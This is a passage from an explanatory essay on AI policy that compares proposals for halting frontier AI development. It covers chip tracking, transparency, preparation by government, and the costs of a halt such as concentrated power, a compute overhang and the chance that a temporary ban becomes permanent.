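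| What a halt requires | Barnett | Fist and Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is happening | Make companies report on their models | Make automated AI research more transparent |
| Deciding in time | Start talks with China before a crisis | Give government the expertise to understand and respond; plan how to manage the risks |
| Enforcing the decision | Track chips; stop chipmaking from spreading; develop ways to monitor chips | Develop technology to verify what AI developers are doing |
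| Bearing the losses | Seek a joint halt, so that neither power falls behind | Extend the American lead; prepare society for harmful uses of AI; create options for international cooperation |

Fist and Khan expect an unprepared government's response to be worse than no response. If automated research became visibly dangerous, the public would demand action, and politicians might pass drastic, badly designed laws. Preparation would make it easier to restrict only the riskiest research.

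Their goal of extending the American lead could conflict with their other goals. One reader commented that it might mean more of the research they want to slow. It would if the lead grew because American companies moved faster, but the lead could also grow because rivals moved more slowly, which is what Amodei wants. According to The Indian Express, he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against theft, and measures to stop competitors from training their models on the outputs of American models without permission. These measures would probably give the United States more time to halt alone, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate a joint halt.

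The tenfold figure strongly supports this third position. If a month of halt will be worth ten times as much later, raising the chance of a later one-month halt by ten percentage points is worth as much as a guaranteed one-month halt today. Anyone who relies on that figure to justify waiting should want governments to spend heavily on preparation now.

However, preparation can't fully preserve the option to halt later. Chip tracking doesn't stop better algorithms from reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, or a company from publishing a model's weights. A government that shared Barnett's worry about research-capable models would have to combine its preparations with a narrow halt on training them.

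### What a halt could cost

A halt could make the world less safe, or give too much power to the wrong people, even if everyone accepted the economic losses. Carlsmith's greatest concern is concentrated power. A global halt, unlike one company's decision to stop, needs an organisation that can make everyone comply. If that organisation allowed some projects to continue for safety research, it would also decide who could build the most advanced AI. Bostrom adds that a halt with an exemption for national security could move development into military programmes, where the public would see less and the risk of an AI-assisted coup might grow.

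The second drawback of a halt is that authoritarian states could gain an advantage. This applies mainly when only some countries halt, but an international agreement wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because a country could cheat in secret. Carlsmith thinks the drawbacks of a particular halt could outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk from AI remained. He still wants governments to try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI.

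A halt may also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends, a problem researchers call an overhang. Suppose a government stops large training runs for two years but allows research and chip production to continue. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each year the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, companies could train with nearly a hundred times as much effective compute when the halt ended as when it began. Without a halt, they would reach the same point gradually, and society would have two years to get used to the intermediate models.

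A government could reduce the overhang that builds up during a halt by also restricting research and chip production, but this would require more inspectors and concentrate more power in the government. Companies could also restart gradually, under a compute limit that rises in stages.

Another worry is that a temporary halt might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks a permanent ban is more likely if a halt grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials impose it for practical reasons. A permanent ban would be most likely under a strictly enforced global agreement, because development could not continue anywhere else.

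How long a halt lasts will depend on how much safety people demand before lifting it. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and he wants to prevent the most dangerous systems until developers know with high confidence how to build them safely. Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof, because other dangers continue during a halt. He favours safety standards at every new level of capability, with a decision each time about whether further delay is worth it, rather than one long pause that solves the problem permanently.

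Waiting probably worsens the problem of concentrated power. Once a model capable of AI research existed, inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips and ordinary customers as well as large data centres. Governments that delay a halt because they fear intrusive control may therefore eventually need much more intrusive control to enforce one.
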